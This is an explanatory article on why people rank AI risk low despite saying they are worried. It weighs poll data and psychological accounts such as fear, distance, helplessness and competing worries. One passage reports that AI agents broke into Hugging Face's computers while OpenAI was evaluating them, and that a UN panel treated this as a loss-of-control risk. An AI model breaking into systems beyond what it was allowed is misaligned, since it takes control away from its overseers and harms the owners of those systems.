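# Why people disengage from questions about AI danger, and how governments have responded to public concern

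## What is meant by avoiding AI risk

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including job loss, misuse and loss of human control. Most people surveyed about it say they are worried. Until late 2026, though, few ranked it among the problems they most wanted their government to solve, and few wrote to an official, joined a protest or changed a vote over it. Some researchers and campaigners explain this gap by avoidance, meaning that people have heard about the danger but turn their attention away from it. Others doubt that anyone is doing this.

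Two polls of American registered voters, taken a week apart in December 2025, give an idea of the gap's size. Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 voters how concerned they were about AI technology, and 63% answered "extremely" or "very", a share that had grown by 7 points in two years, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported. For Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025), 1,000 voters looked at a list of 22 issues and picked the five that the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7% picked AI. If both figures held for the whole electorate, then at least 56 voters in every hundred were very worried about AI and still left it out of their five. (The 7% had become 21% by October 2026, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).)

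### The dangers and the people who warn of them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, sorts the dangers of AI into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from chatbots making up facts to people losing control of AI systems. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include job losses and people becoming less able to think and choose for themselves. Some of these harms, such as fraud and fake intimate images, are already well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are.

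According to that review, published in February 2026, current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, however. That summer, AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) broke into the computers of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. The incident was the subject of the first brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, which announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It did not predict a severe case, but it concluded that stopping this one incident gives no assurance about more capable agents. The most severe category is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of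 humanity's prospects.

The warnings come from eminent scientists and from the heads of the companies that build the systems. In May 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced. In September 2026 Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three global threats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. Bengio also chaired the February review and co-chairs the UN panel, so the four warnings are not independent, although many other experts backed each of the joint documents.

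### Concern, salience, knowledge and engagement

Concern is how worried people say they are when surveyed about an issue. Pollsters measure it with rating questions, which cover one issue at a time, so respondents can say they are more worried about AI without saying they are less worried about crime. Voters in the Fox News poll rated ten issues, and majorities were extremely or very concerned about every one, with AI eighth. The possible answers were "extremely", "very", "not very" and "not at all", with no "somewhat", so a mildly uneasy voter had to choose "very" or "not very".

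Worry also depends on who would be affected. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a short account of a large review of AI surveys, that more people worry about AI's effect on employment in general than about their own jobs. They warn that small changes in terminology can change the answers substantially.

Salience is how high people rank an issue against others when they must choose. Here one issue can gain only if another loses. The list of 22 is one way to force the choice. With five picks each, an issue of average standing would draw about 23% of voters, so AI's 7% was less than a third of par. Other pollsters offer no list, which tests what comes to mind unprompted:

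- In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), adults named up to five problems in their own words, and AI missed the top ten.
- Napolitan News Service (2025) asked voters for the single most important political issue, and technology of any kind rounded to 0%.

In maxdiff, a more elaborate method, people pick the most important issue from each of several small batches, and researchers compute a full ranking from the picks. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), made with the campaign group America Is All In, used this method in March 2026. AI ranked 30th of 40 issues but was rising faster than any other.

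Knowledge means what a person can correctly state about the issue. The proper way to measure it is a quiz with right and wrong answers. Many survey researchers instead ask people how much they have heard, which is cheaper but measures confidence as well as knowledge. How often people use AI is also a poor measure, because someone can talk to a chatbot every day without knowing what its developers fear. In *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), about half the voters surveyed used AI tools at least once a week, yet most had heard little or nothing about the building of new data centres.

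People engage with an issue when they seek information about it, talk about it, vote on it, write to officials or protest. Recorded behaviour is the best evidence of engagement, because people tend to overstate what they have done and what they intend to do. Search data are one such record. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement and the international summit that followed it. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The paper makes a case for mobilising the public, and it treats the low search counts as proof that talk of extinction does not work. The counts alone cannot prove this, because they miss everyone who read about the subject without typing those words and do not show why other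 people did not search.

The same person can score very differently on these four measures, more so than poll headlines suggest. Denise, an invented voter, runs the office of a plumbing firm in Ohio. She tells a pollster that she is very concerned about AI. Her nephew's illustration work has dried up, and a faked video of a senator fooled her. Asked for five priorities, she picks prices, health care, Social Security, crime and housing, because her rent has gone up and her mother is ill. She cannot explain loss of control or name a law on AI, and her only search about AI all year was for how to switch off the assistant on her phone. She has answered honestly, yet she scores high on concern and close to zero on the other three measures. She would also have backed more regulation if the pollster had asked, as did 60% of the voters in the same December survey that produced the 7%, but agreeing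 to a policy takes no more effort than rating one's concern.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) notes that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Yet the vast majority of the questions in its database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023 measured what people think. The evidence is thinnest on behaviour, which is what needs explaining.

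### Avoiding, ignoring, disagreeing and giving up

Denise's answers don't show that she avoids anything. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of work in economics and psychology, uses the word only when a person knows that the information is available and either could have it free or would turn it down even if it were free. Investors who stop checking their portfolios when the market falls are a standard example.

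Suppose Denise gets a news alert about the UN panel's findings. She can see what it is about, the article is free, and she has time to read it, but she swipes the alert away because the last one kept her awake. This is information avoidance, and because she does it to escape a painful feeling, it is also defensive avoidance, the kind that most writers on AI risk have in mind. People can have other motives too. For example, a manager may prefer not to learn what a new AI tool does with customer records so that nobody can blame him later.

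A person who has never heard about AI risk is uninformed rather than avoiding the subject, and the remedy is to inform them. A person who lacks the time to read about it is harder to classify, because even free information takes time to read. The *International AI Safety Report* is free to download but runs to more than 150 pages. Someone who leaves it unread may have reasonably decided that one citizen's knowledge would change too little to justify the effort. Political economists call this rational ignorance. Distinguishing it from avoidance would require knowing whether the person would still decline if reading took no effort, which ordinary polls do not measure.

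Someone who reads a warning about AI and concludes that it is wrong has not avoided it. Bengio told the Security Council that many people suspect the companies' statements are a marketing stunt, and said he understood the distrust. A reader who judged in the spring of 2026 that AI could not yet escape human control agreed with the leading international review. But Golman and his co-authors count biased interpretation as a form of information avoidance, so a person who dismisses an argument because it is frightening, rather than because it is weak, is avoiding it. An observer may not be able to tell which reason applies.

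Other people give up. They know of the danger and believe in it, but think that nothing they or their government do will help. Psychologists would call this low efficacy, meaning that they doubt that an effective remedy exists or that they could carry it out. They may still read every article on the subject. Distrust of government, which could contribute to such resignation, is common. In AP-NORC's December poll, 66% of adults had little or no confidence that the federal government would make progress on the country's important problems. But that distrust applied to all problems, including inflation, so it cannot by itself explain why AI ranked so far below inflation.

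Any of these states could produce a low ranking, because each could lead a voter to leave AI out of their five choices. Voters may also leave it out for other reasons. A voter who would have put AI sixth looks the same in the results as one who would have put it last, and a voter who sees AI as a matter for companies or parents may leave it off a list of jobs for Congress while worrying about it a good deal. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence.

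| Why AI is missing from the five choices | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Never heard of the danger | Wrong answers in a quiz, and interest once told |
| No time to learn | Interest rises when the same facts take one minute instead of an hour |
| Heard and disagreed | Knows the argument, and gives reasons for rating the harm unlikely |
| Gave up | Rates the danger high and every remedy useless |
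| Avoids the subject | Turns down short, free information, and does so more often when it is frightening |
| Has more pressing worries | Ranks AI just below the cut, with no sign of the rest |

There are four competing explanations of public disengagement from AI risk. In the fear account, people find the danger so dreadful that they turn away from it, as they do from reminders of their own death. In the distance account, the danger is too abstract and too unlike anything in their lives to hold their attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for both. In the third account, people are frightened and informed enough but can't see anything useful they could do. In the fourth, people aren't avoiding AI risk. They give it a low priority because they have more pressing concerns, such as rent, or because they have judged the warnings wrong. Different people may fit different accounts.

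A separate question is whether governments have responded to the concern that does exist. Political scientists use the term "policy responsiveness" for how much policy changes when public opinion changes. Salience, or how important the public considers an issue, directly affects it. Drawing on earlier research, Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely decide the outcome when an issue is a low priority for the public. A government may then regulate AI without pressure from voters, or disappoint a worried majority and lose few votes.

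## The view that people look away because the danger frightens them

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* sets out this view in full for general readers. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems, argues that most people first react to the idea of extinction with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief". In its account, bad news hurts, so people deny it or compartmentalise, keeping what they know apart from how they live. They then need another explanation for why scientists keep warning them, and two are easy to find: AI companies are hyping their products, or the worried scientists belong to a kind of cult. PauseAI concedes that both explanations fit some of the facts, since companies often lie and people in AI safety use a lot of jargon, but it thinks people adopt them mainly for comfort.

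According to campaigners, strangers often agree that the warnings may be right but say they don't want to look into the danger because it sounds so bad. On forums where AI safety researchers write, people more often discuss denial among scientists. One psychotherapist described a fictional researcher who gets annoyed when a journalist asks about extinction, lists reasons not to worry, and keeps repeating them in his head after the interview.

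PauseAI's essay also says that fear often sets in only after someone has thought about the subject for a long time, and that superintelligent AI triggers none of our inborn fears, such as the fear of heights or of big animals with sharp teeth. This is a problem for the view, because if the ridicule comes first and the fear much later, fear of AI can't explain the ridicule. A defender could answer that people anticipate the dread and turn away before they feel it. That claim needs its own evidence, and some of the best comes from a scientist who says he did something like this.

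### Researchers with a career at stake

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He wrote that he had long minimised his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He described himself as "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that the catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that other people would find the fixes in time.

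Psychologists use the term cognitive dissonance for the discomfort behind this, which arises when someone holds two beliefs that clash, in this case "I do good work" and "my work may help to cause a disaster". The person can remove the clash by giving up the work, by deciding that the disaster is unlikely or far off, or by adding a belief that reconciles the other two, such as that the field needs careful people. Giving up the work means losing a career and an income, so changing a belief is easier in the short term. A chip engineer, or a couple whose retirement savings are in AI shares, would face the same pressure. In an interview with Pillay (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2024), Bengio called humans "very good at cognitive dissonance" when it helps them reach their goals, save face or fit into a group.

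Bengio's earliest long account, the 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, is more mixed. He says that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the control of AI, followed the argument, and carried on, "somehow looking the other way". But he also gives ordinary reasons for carrying on. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two it impressed him. After GPT-4 he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and his concern grew over the same months.

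Someone with the same forecasts but no career at stake would also have been calm in 2019 and worried in 2023. Bengio's behaviour therefore fits both explanations, and only his own account of his motives favours dissonance. He knows his mind better than anyone else does, but people also reconstruct their motives in hindsight, and he wrote the starker version later, to persuade researchers to leave their employers. He read a whole book on the subject, so he did not avoid information in the narrow sense, though he may have avoided the conclusion.

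Dissonance theory has more trouble explaining other insiders. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger has as much at stake in AI as anyone, yet he warns of the danger publicly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who accept that the race is happening, think it may well spiral out of control, and try to make their own work as safe as they can. A dissonance theorist can say that such people have added a belief ("better me than someone careless") instead of dropping one. But then the theory accounts for both researchers who dismiss the danger and researchers who proclaim it, and gives no way to predict which a given researcher will do.

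Few members of the public have built their identity on AI. Denise, the invented office manager from Ohio who is very concerned about AI but never reads about it, has no career in the field to defend. If fear keeps her from reading, the reason must be something other than protecting a professional identity.

### Turning down free news

Economists have a candidate in the ostrich effect, the tendency to avoid information that one fears will be upsetting. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, studied it in investors. (Real ostriches don't bury their heads in the sand, as a footnote in the paper points out.)

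Karlsson and colleagues model an investor who hears on the news how the stock market has done. She can log in, quickly and for free, to see what happened to her own shares, or she can wait until she finds out anyway. They assume that knowing has a stronger emotional impact than suspecting, by a factor of 1 + α. Looking has an advantage after a loss, because she starts getting used to it at once. If she waits, a fraction θ of the expected change will still feel like news when it arrives. Leaving aside her attitude to risk, looking is better than waiting by (α − θ)m, where m is the market's move.

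Suppose that α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2. After a fall of 10 points, looking costs her 15 units of pain, whereas waiting costs 10 now and 2 later. After a rise of 10 points she gets 15 units of pleasure by looking and only 12 by waiting. So she logs in after the rise and stays away after the fall. (If θ were larger than α, she would do the reverse.)

Data on Scandinavian and American investors matched the pattern, with investors checking their accounts more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. Since a flat market brings no large losses, part of the effect may be the pleasure of looking at gains rather than the fear of looking at losses. The effect is also not universal. Loewenstein, Seppi and colleagues, in *The Ostrich Effect*, followed daily account look-ups at a large asset manager for two years and sorted investors into "ostriches" and their opposites.

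Similarly, Golman and colleagues report that people at risk of a disease often avoid finding out whether they have it. For example, most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder with no cure, decline the genetic test.

The absence of a cure matters a great deal. In the basic version of the investor model, the news has no practical use, and Karlsson and colleagues note that useful news would tip the investor towards looking. A small calculation shows by how much. Suppose that someone will seek out a piece of news if

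p(qb − c) + (1 − p)r > 0

Here p is the chance that the news is bad, q is the chance that the person's own action would then avert the harm, and b is the benefit of averting it. The dread of learning bad news is c, and r is the relief of learning that all is well. The formula leaves out reading time, which is what matters in rational ignorance.

Suppose Denise finds a lump and could have it tested. She puts the chance of bad news at 0.3, and treatment would work half the time. With b at 100, c at 5 and r at 1, the test is worth 0.3 × (50 − 5) + 0.7 × 1, or 14.2. She dreads the result but books the appointment. Later, an alert about AI appears on her phone. She puts the chance of bad news at 0.3 again and feels the same dread, but she thinks her own chance of averting the harm is one in ten thousand. Reading the alert is worth 0.3 × (0.01 − 5) + 0.7 × 1, or about −0.8, so she dismisses it.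 These numbers are invented, and changing them one at a time shows which ones affect the result most.

| Case (p = 0.3 and r = 1 throughout) | q | b | c | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical test | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | +14.2 |
| AI news | 0.0001 | 100 | 5 | −0.8 |
| AI news, no dread | 0.0001 | 100 | 0 | +0.7 |
| AI news, harm counted 300 times as heavily | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 5 | +0.1 |

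Without dread, Denise would read the alert. But she dreads the medical test just as much and still takes it. Fear stops her only when she also thinks she can do nothing, and she would read about AI too if she believed she had even a 3% chance of averting the harm. So in this model, the fear account explains why people look away only when combined with the account in which they see nothing useful they could do.

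The last row concerns how heavily Denise weighs the catastrophe. The first two cases give a catastrophe that could kill everyone the same weight as one woman's illness. If Denise weighed the catastrophe more than about 270 times as heavily as the illness, she would read on despite her tiny influence. The result therefore also assumes that she counts only the harm to herself or that her feelings don't grow with the size of the disaster.

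The model also predicts that an alarming event will make people who feel able to act more likely to read the news and people who feel powerless more likely to avoid it, which researchers could test. When Denise puts the probability of bad news about AI at 0.1, reading is worth +0.4 to her, so she reads. At 0.5 it is worth −2.0, so she doesn't. For the medical test, the value rises over the same range, from 5.4 to 23.

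The investor and patient studies apply less to AI than the people who cite them tend to suppose. An investor who logs in to an account or a patient who has a blood test learns something personal, and the result is usually definite. An article on loss of control tells Denise nothing about herself in particular, and she will probably finish it about as uncertain as she began, so she has less to dread from reading it and less relief to hope for. The studies do show that people sometimes refuse free and useful information because of how it would make them feel, which some economists once thought irrational or impossible. To show that this happens with AI, someone would have to offer people free news about it and count the refusals, which neither the campaigners nor the economists above did.

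### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to explain why talk of extinction would put people off. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed the theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, people know that they will die and would be terrified if they dwelt on it. They control this terror by feeling like valuable members of something that will outlast them, such as a nation, a religion or a family. When something reminds them of death, they cling harder to these things and turn against anyone who questions them.

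Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention at first but then sets off these defences, so most people dismiss it. They add that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". Terror management theory could support a stronger claim than theirs, because human extinction would also destroy the nations, religions and families that people use to console themselves about dying.

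Researchers have reported effects of death reminders in several hundred experiments since the 1980s, and the reported effects are often unusually large. In a typical 1994 experiment, Greenberg and his co-authors asked some American participants to reflect on their own death and gave a control group another task. Everyone then judged two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. The participants who had thought about death favoured the pro-American writer more strongly than the control group did.

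In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) tried to repeat that study with more than 2,200 people in 21 American laboratories, and they expected to succeed. To test whether expert advice improves replications, they had about half of the labs work out the procedure alone and gave the rest one that the team had drawn up with help from several of the original authors. Neither group of labs found the effect. Klein and colleagues wrote that researchers now need a convincing demonstration of the effect before they can have confidence in the field, though they did not conclude that the effect is unreal.

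At least one original author had told the team that they would not run the study around the election of Donald Trump, when the labs collected their data (September 2016 to May 2017). That is a reasonable worry about an experiment on American patriotism. After the results came out, defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, argued that the team should have left out labs with too few participants, and that an effect then appeared in the labs that had taken advice. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalysed the data under every inclusion rule that anyone had proposed, and found evidence against the effect in most of the analyses. *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* argued that the failed replications had neglected crucial points of method and theory, but its own studies, designed to correct this, also found no significant effect.

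Another large project tested a part of the theory more closely related to avoidance. Terror management researchers have held that people first push thoughts of death out of mind and that the thoughts return after a delay. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 3,447 people in 11 countries on how readily such thoughts come to mind. They came most readily straight after people had imagined their own death and less readily after a delay, the opposite of the pattern those researchers describe.

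Even if thinking about death reliably made people rate a patriotic writer more highly, that wouldn't show that it makes them refuse to read about AI. Terror management theorists also describe a more direct defence, in which people who are consciously thinking about death change the subject or tell themselves that it is far off. That defence would be the relevant one for AI, and *Many Labs 4* did not test it. The failed replication therefore doesn't refute the idea that people avoid talk of extinction, but it removes much of the support that Trippenbach and colleagues claim for it.

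Some of their own evidence also counts against this view. Reports of chatbot-linked suicides, including a teenager's, prompted people to search for "AI regulation" even though the reports were about death. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved public opinion. They say it did so because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, and that people responded to the suicides because any parent can imagine losing a child. Both explanations may be right, but in both, whether people engage depends on how familiar the danger is, and the reminder of death does not seem to drive them away.

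### Numbness and silence

Writers on AI risk also borrow the term "psychic numbing", often without noticing that it has two meanings. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used it for what Hiroshima survivors described to him, which was seeing so much horror that they stopped feeling it. One man whom the authorities had put to work on mass cremations handled the bodies with almost no emotion, and was horrified years later at how businesslike he had been.

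The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the same term for a milder and more common effect, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the numbers. Donors give more to one hungry child with a name and a photograph than to an appeal that cites millions of victims. PauseAI makes the same point about extinction, arguing that a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people should weigh as much as the certain death of 80 million, but that hardly anyone feels that it does.

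Only Lifton's numbing is a defence against horror, and it follows direct exposure to a catastrophe, which the public has not had with AI. Slovic's numbing doesn't require fear. People who are numb in his sense have no dread to escape, because they never felt anything about the number. Slovic's numbing could well explain why Denise gives extinction no more weight than a lump, but if so, it counts against the claim that she is too frightened to look.

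Social norms can also keep frightened people from talking about a danger. For her book *Living in Denial* (2011), the sociologist Kari Norgaard lived in a rural Norwegian community during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001, when the snow came late and the lake ice was too thin for fishing. Residents knew about climate change and many were troubled by it, but they rarely raised it in conversation or in local politics. Norgaard traced this silence to shared rules of behaviour. People expected one another to keep small talk light, control their feelings, and use local meetings for local problems. These rules left worried people with nowhere to raise the subject, and they suited people who felt afraid, guilty or helpless about it. Norgaard called this socially organised denial, which can occur without any individual denying anything.

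PauseAI describes something like it with AI. When a journalist first asked about extinction in the White House briefing room, people laughed, which made it harder for the next person to ask. The AI researcher Jeff Clune recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Politicians who fear saying something wrong about a technical subject may avoid it.

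## The view that the danger feels too distant and abstract

People can also ignore a danger without being afraid of it. Denise, whose firm repairs burst pipes, finds them easy to think about because she has seen photographs of ruined kitchens, knows what a new floor costs, and knows that most of the calls come in January. Loss of control of an AI system has no precedent she could remember, and she can't picture it or say when it might happen. According to the distance account, this is enough to explain why she doesn't read about it. On that account she isn't avoiding dread, because she has never thought about the subject long enough to feel any.

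Campaigners need to know whether people disengage because they are frightened or because the danger feels distant, since a more vivid warning should repel a frightened person but attract an indifferent one. Trippenbach and colleagues present the case for distance, noting that nobody has ever been "disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines", so accepting that it could happen feels like a leap of faith to most people, however good the argument. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Distance evidently doesn't stop people from saying they are concerned, so proponents of this view need to explain why so few do more than that.

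### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 of the 152 thought most of them appear more often in first place. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

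People have no examples to recall of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead try to imagine a story that leads to it, and judge it impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. They cited Robert Kates's research on flood plains, where managers seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. This is the part of the theory that matters for AI, but it has the least evidence. Judgments about letter frequency can be checked against actual counts, whereas for unique events Tversky and Kahneman offered examples and what they called speculation.

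Trippenbach and colleagues also rely on the self-reference effect. In *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977) showed 32 students 40 adjectives and asked a question about each. The questions were about letter size for ten of the words, rhyme for another ten, and meaning for another ten. For the last ten, the students said whether the word described them. In a surprise memory test afterward, the students recalled an average of 2.84 of the ten words they had compared with themselves, 1.33 of the ten they had judged for meaning, and fewer than one from each of the other sets.

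That is a large effect, but it concerns how well people remember adjectives a few minutes later. Whether it also governs which dangers they pay attention to is a guess, if a plausible one. Nor does the self seem to be special. In a 1979 experiment that *Emotion and the self* describes, Bower and Gilligan found that relating words to one's mother helped memory just as much. If the effect does extend to dangers, then, AI wouldn't have to threaten Denise herself. Her nephew's lost illustration work might do. (In the test of 18 messages by Trippenbach and colleagues, people without children also responded well to warnings about children.)

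The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed a broader theory of psychological distance. It holds that people think more abstractly about events that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or happening to other people. In experiments published in 1998, students who imagined reading a science fiction book next year tended to describe the purpose, such as broadening their horizons, while those who imagined reading it tomorrow tended to describe the action, such as turning pages. An AI catastrophe is remote for Denise in most of these ways, so the theory predicts that she will think of it as "a threat to humanity" rather than as a particular day when the payroll system stops following her commands.

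People who find AI danger distant would not necessarily act if it felt closer. Climate campaigners spent years trying to make climate change feel closer because they thought its distance kept people from acting. Anne van Valkengoed and her co-authors reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that most people already saw climate change as close, and that seeing it as distant did not reliably stop people from acting.

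### Growth that looks slow at first

The remaining mechanism is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it multiplies. A quantity that doubles every six months reaches 64 times its starting value in three years, but a person who sees the first doubling and extends it in a straight line expects it to reach only 7 times that value.

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the founding experiment in 1975. They showed people a short series of rising numbers, such as yearly readings of a pollution index, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Often two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value.

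People in these experiments underestimated exponential growth by even more than a straight-line projection would. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) explain in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that people behaved as if they multiplied by the same factor at every step, but the factor was much too small. If the true factor is e^b, people used about αe^(βb), where α was 1 or a little more and β was typically below 0.2. When a quantity doubles at each step, e^b is 2, so with α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would multiply by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, at each step after the one they had seen.

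| Time | Doubling every six months | Straight line | Factor too small (α = 1, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 16 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 3 years | 64 | 7 | 4.0 |

The exact numbers from the 1975 study should be treated with caution. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the study "seriously flawed" and warns against citing it blindly. But the evidence for the bias doesn't depend on that study. Tversky and Kahneman had already given people five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the median answer was 512, far below the correct answer of 40,320.

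The wording of a growth figure also affects how badly people underestimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people to predict the spread of a disease. When participants were told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000 when the answer was almost a million. When they were told that cases doubled every three days, which is practically the same growth, 67% guessed too low and the median rose to 256,000. People would probably understand a forecast about AI better as a doubling time than as a percentage.

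The best evidence that this bias affects politics comes from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by about 46%. In a later experiment, all participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and predicted the total 15 days ahead. Some first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the others', and they were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown.

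So a short exercise in arithmetic changed what people wanted their government to do, at least while the virus was all over the news. Trippenbach and colleagues think the same bias makes forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress, feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. But the exercise may not work as well for AI. Anyone can count cases of a virus, and twice as many cases means roughly twice as much illness. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a useful AI agent from one that escapes human control, so Denise could do the sum correctly and still not know when to worry. She might also doubt that the doubling will continue, and better arithmetic can't settle that disagreement about AI.

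### Competition from other worries

Even when people can picture a danger, other worries can distract them from it. The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one thing makes them worry less about another. If she is right, worrying about rent could push AI out of someone's mind, however vividly anyone described the danger.

Ranking low in a list of priorities is no evidence for this, because a ranking makes issues compete however worried voters are about each one. A proper test requires people to rate each worry separately, preferably the same people before and after a large new threat arrives. Several teams used the pandemic to test whether concern about climate change fell.

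Studies have produced conflicting results on whether concern about climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Darrick Evensen and his co-authors surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign of a fall. Their respondents even considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Liam Beiser-McGrath found a decline in a different panel of British residents. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that people tweeted less about climate change as the pandemic got worse, but people can stop tweeting about something that still worries them.

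A 2023 study by Matthew Sisco, Weber and others distinguished attention from worry, which may reconcile some of these findings. Attention to the pandemic displaced attention to climate change, but people who worried more about the virus tended to worry more about the climate too. The limited pool therefore seems to be one of attention rather than worry, contrary to Weber's earlier idea.

The limited-attention version fits AI better than the original limited-worry version. If people could worry about only a few issues at once, majorities would be unlikely to say they were extremely or very concerned about all ten issues in the Fox News poll. If their attention is limited instead, they would still rate AI as a high concern while they talked and read about prices. However, climate change had decades to become a settled concern before 2020, and a newer worry such as AI may be easier to displace.

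### Other people's jobs

If distance matters, people should fear AI more for society than for themselves, and at first sight they do. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 about the next 20 years, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). When Gallup asked workers about their own jobs, only 27% worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

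One explanation is optimism bias, people's tendency to believe they are less at risk than their peers of misfortunes such as cancer, divorce or a car accident. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, Andrew Critch includes it among the biases he expects to distort judgements of AI risk, which he chose because he thought they had replicated well. Critch had AI developers in mind, but office managers should be just as prone to it.

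The two answers may both be accurate. Suppose every American believed that AI would abolish one job in five over 20 years, at a steady pace. All of them would tell Pew that they expected fewer jobs. Yet the average worker would face a risk of only about 5% over the next five years, and could honestly tell Gallup that she wasn't worried. Pew also asked all adults, many of them retired, what they expected, while Gallup asked workers whether they worried about jobs becoming obsolete "soon", as Ford (2026) reports in *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*.

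Another Gallup question comes closer to measuring expectations, and the answers show that American workers as a group are hardly complacent. In February 2026, about 18% of workers thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, according to the news site LatestLY. If "likely" means a better than even chance and those workers are right about the odds, at least 9% of jobs will go in that time.

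To detect optimism bias, a pollster would have to ask workers to compare themselves with others in similar jobs. But even if nearly everyone claimed to be safer than average, most of them could be right, as the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn have argued. If ten of a hundred workers face a 41% risk of losing their jobs and the other ninety face a 1% risk, the average risk is 5%, and those ninety are right to call themselves safer than average.

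Optimism bias also can't explain why people disengage from the danger of human extinction. It is the belief that a misfortune will happen to other people instead of oneself, and extinction would happen to everyone. Someone can be too hopeful about humanity as a whole, but that is a different error and needs its own evidence.

Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, found that people who use AI at work at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as people who use it a few times a month or year. The distance account predicts this, because contact with AI should make the danger feel closer. But the same pattern would appear if people in the most exposed jobs, such as translators, used AI the most.

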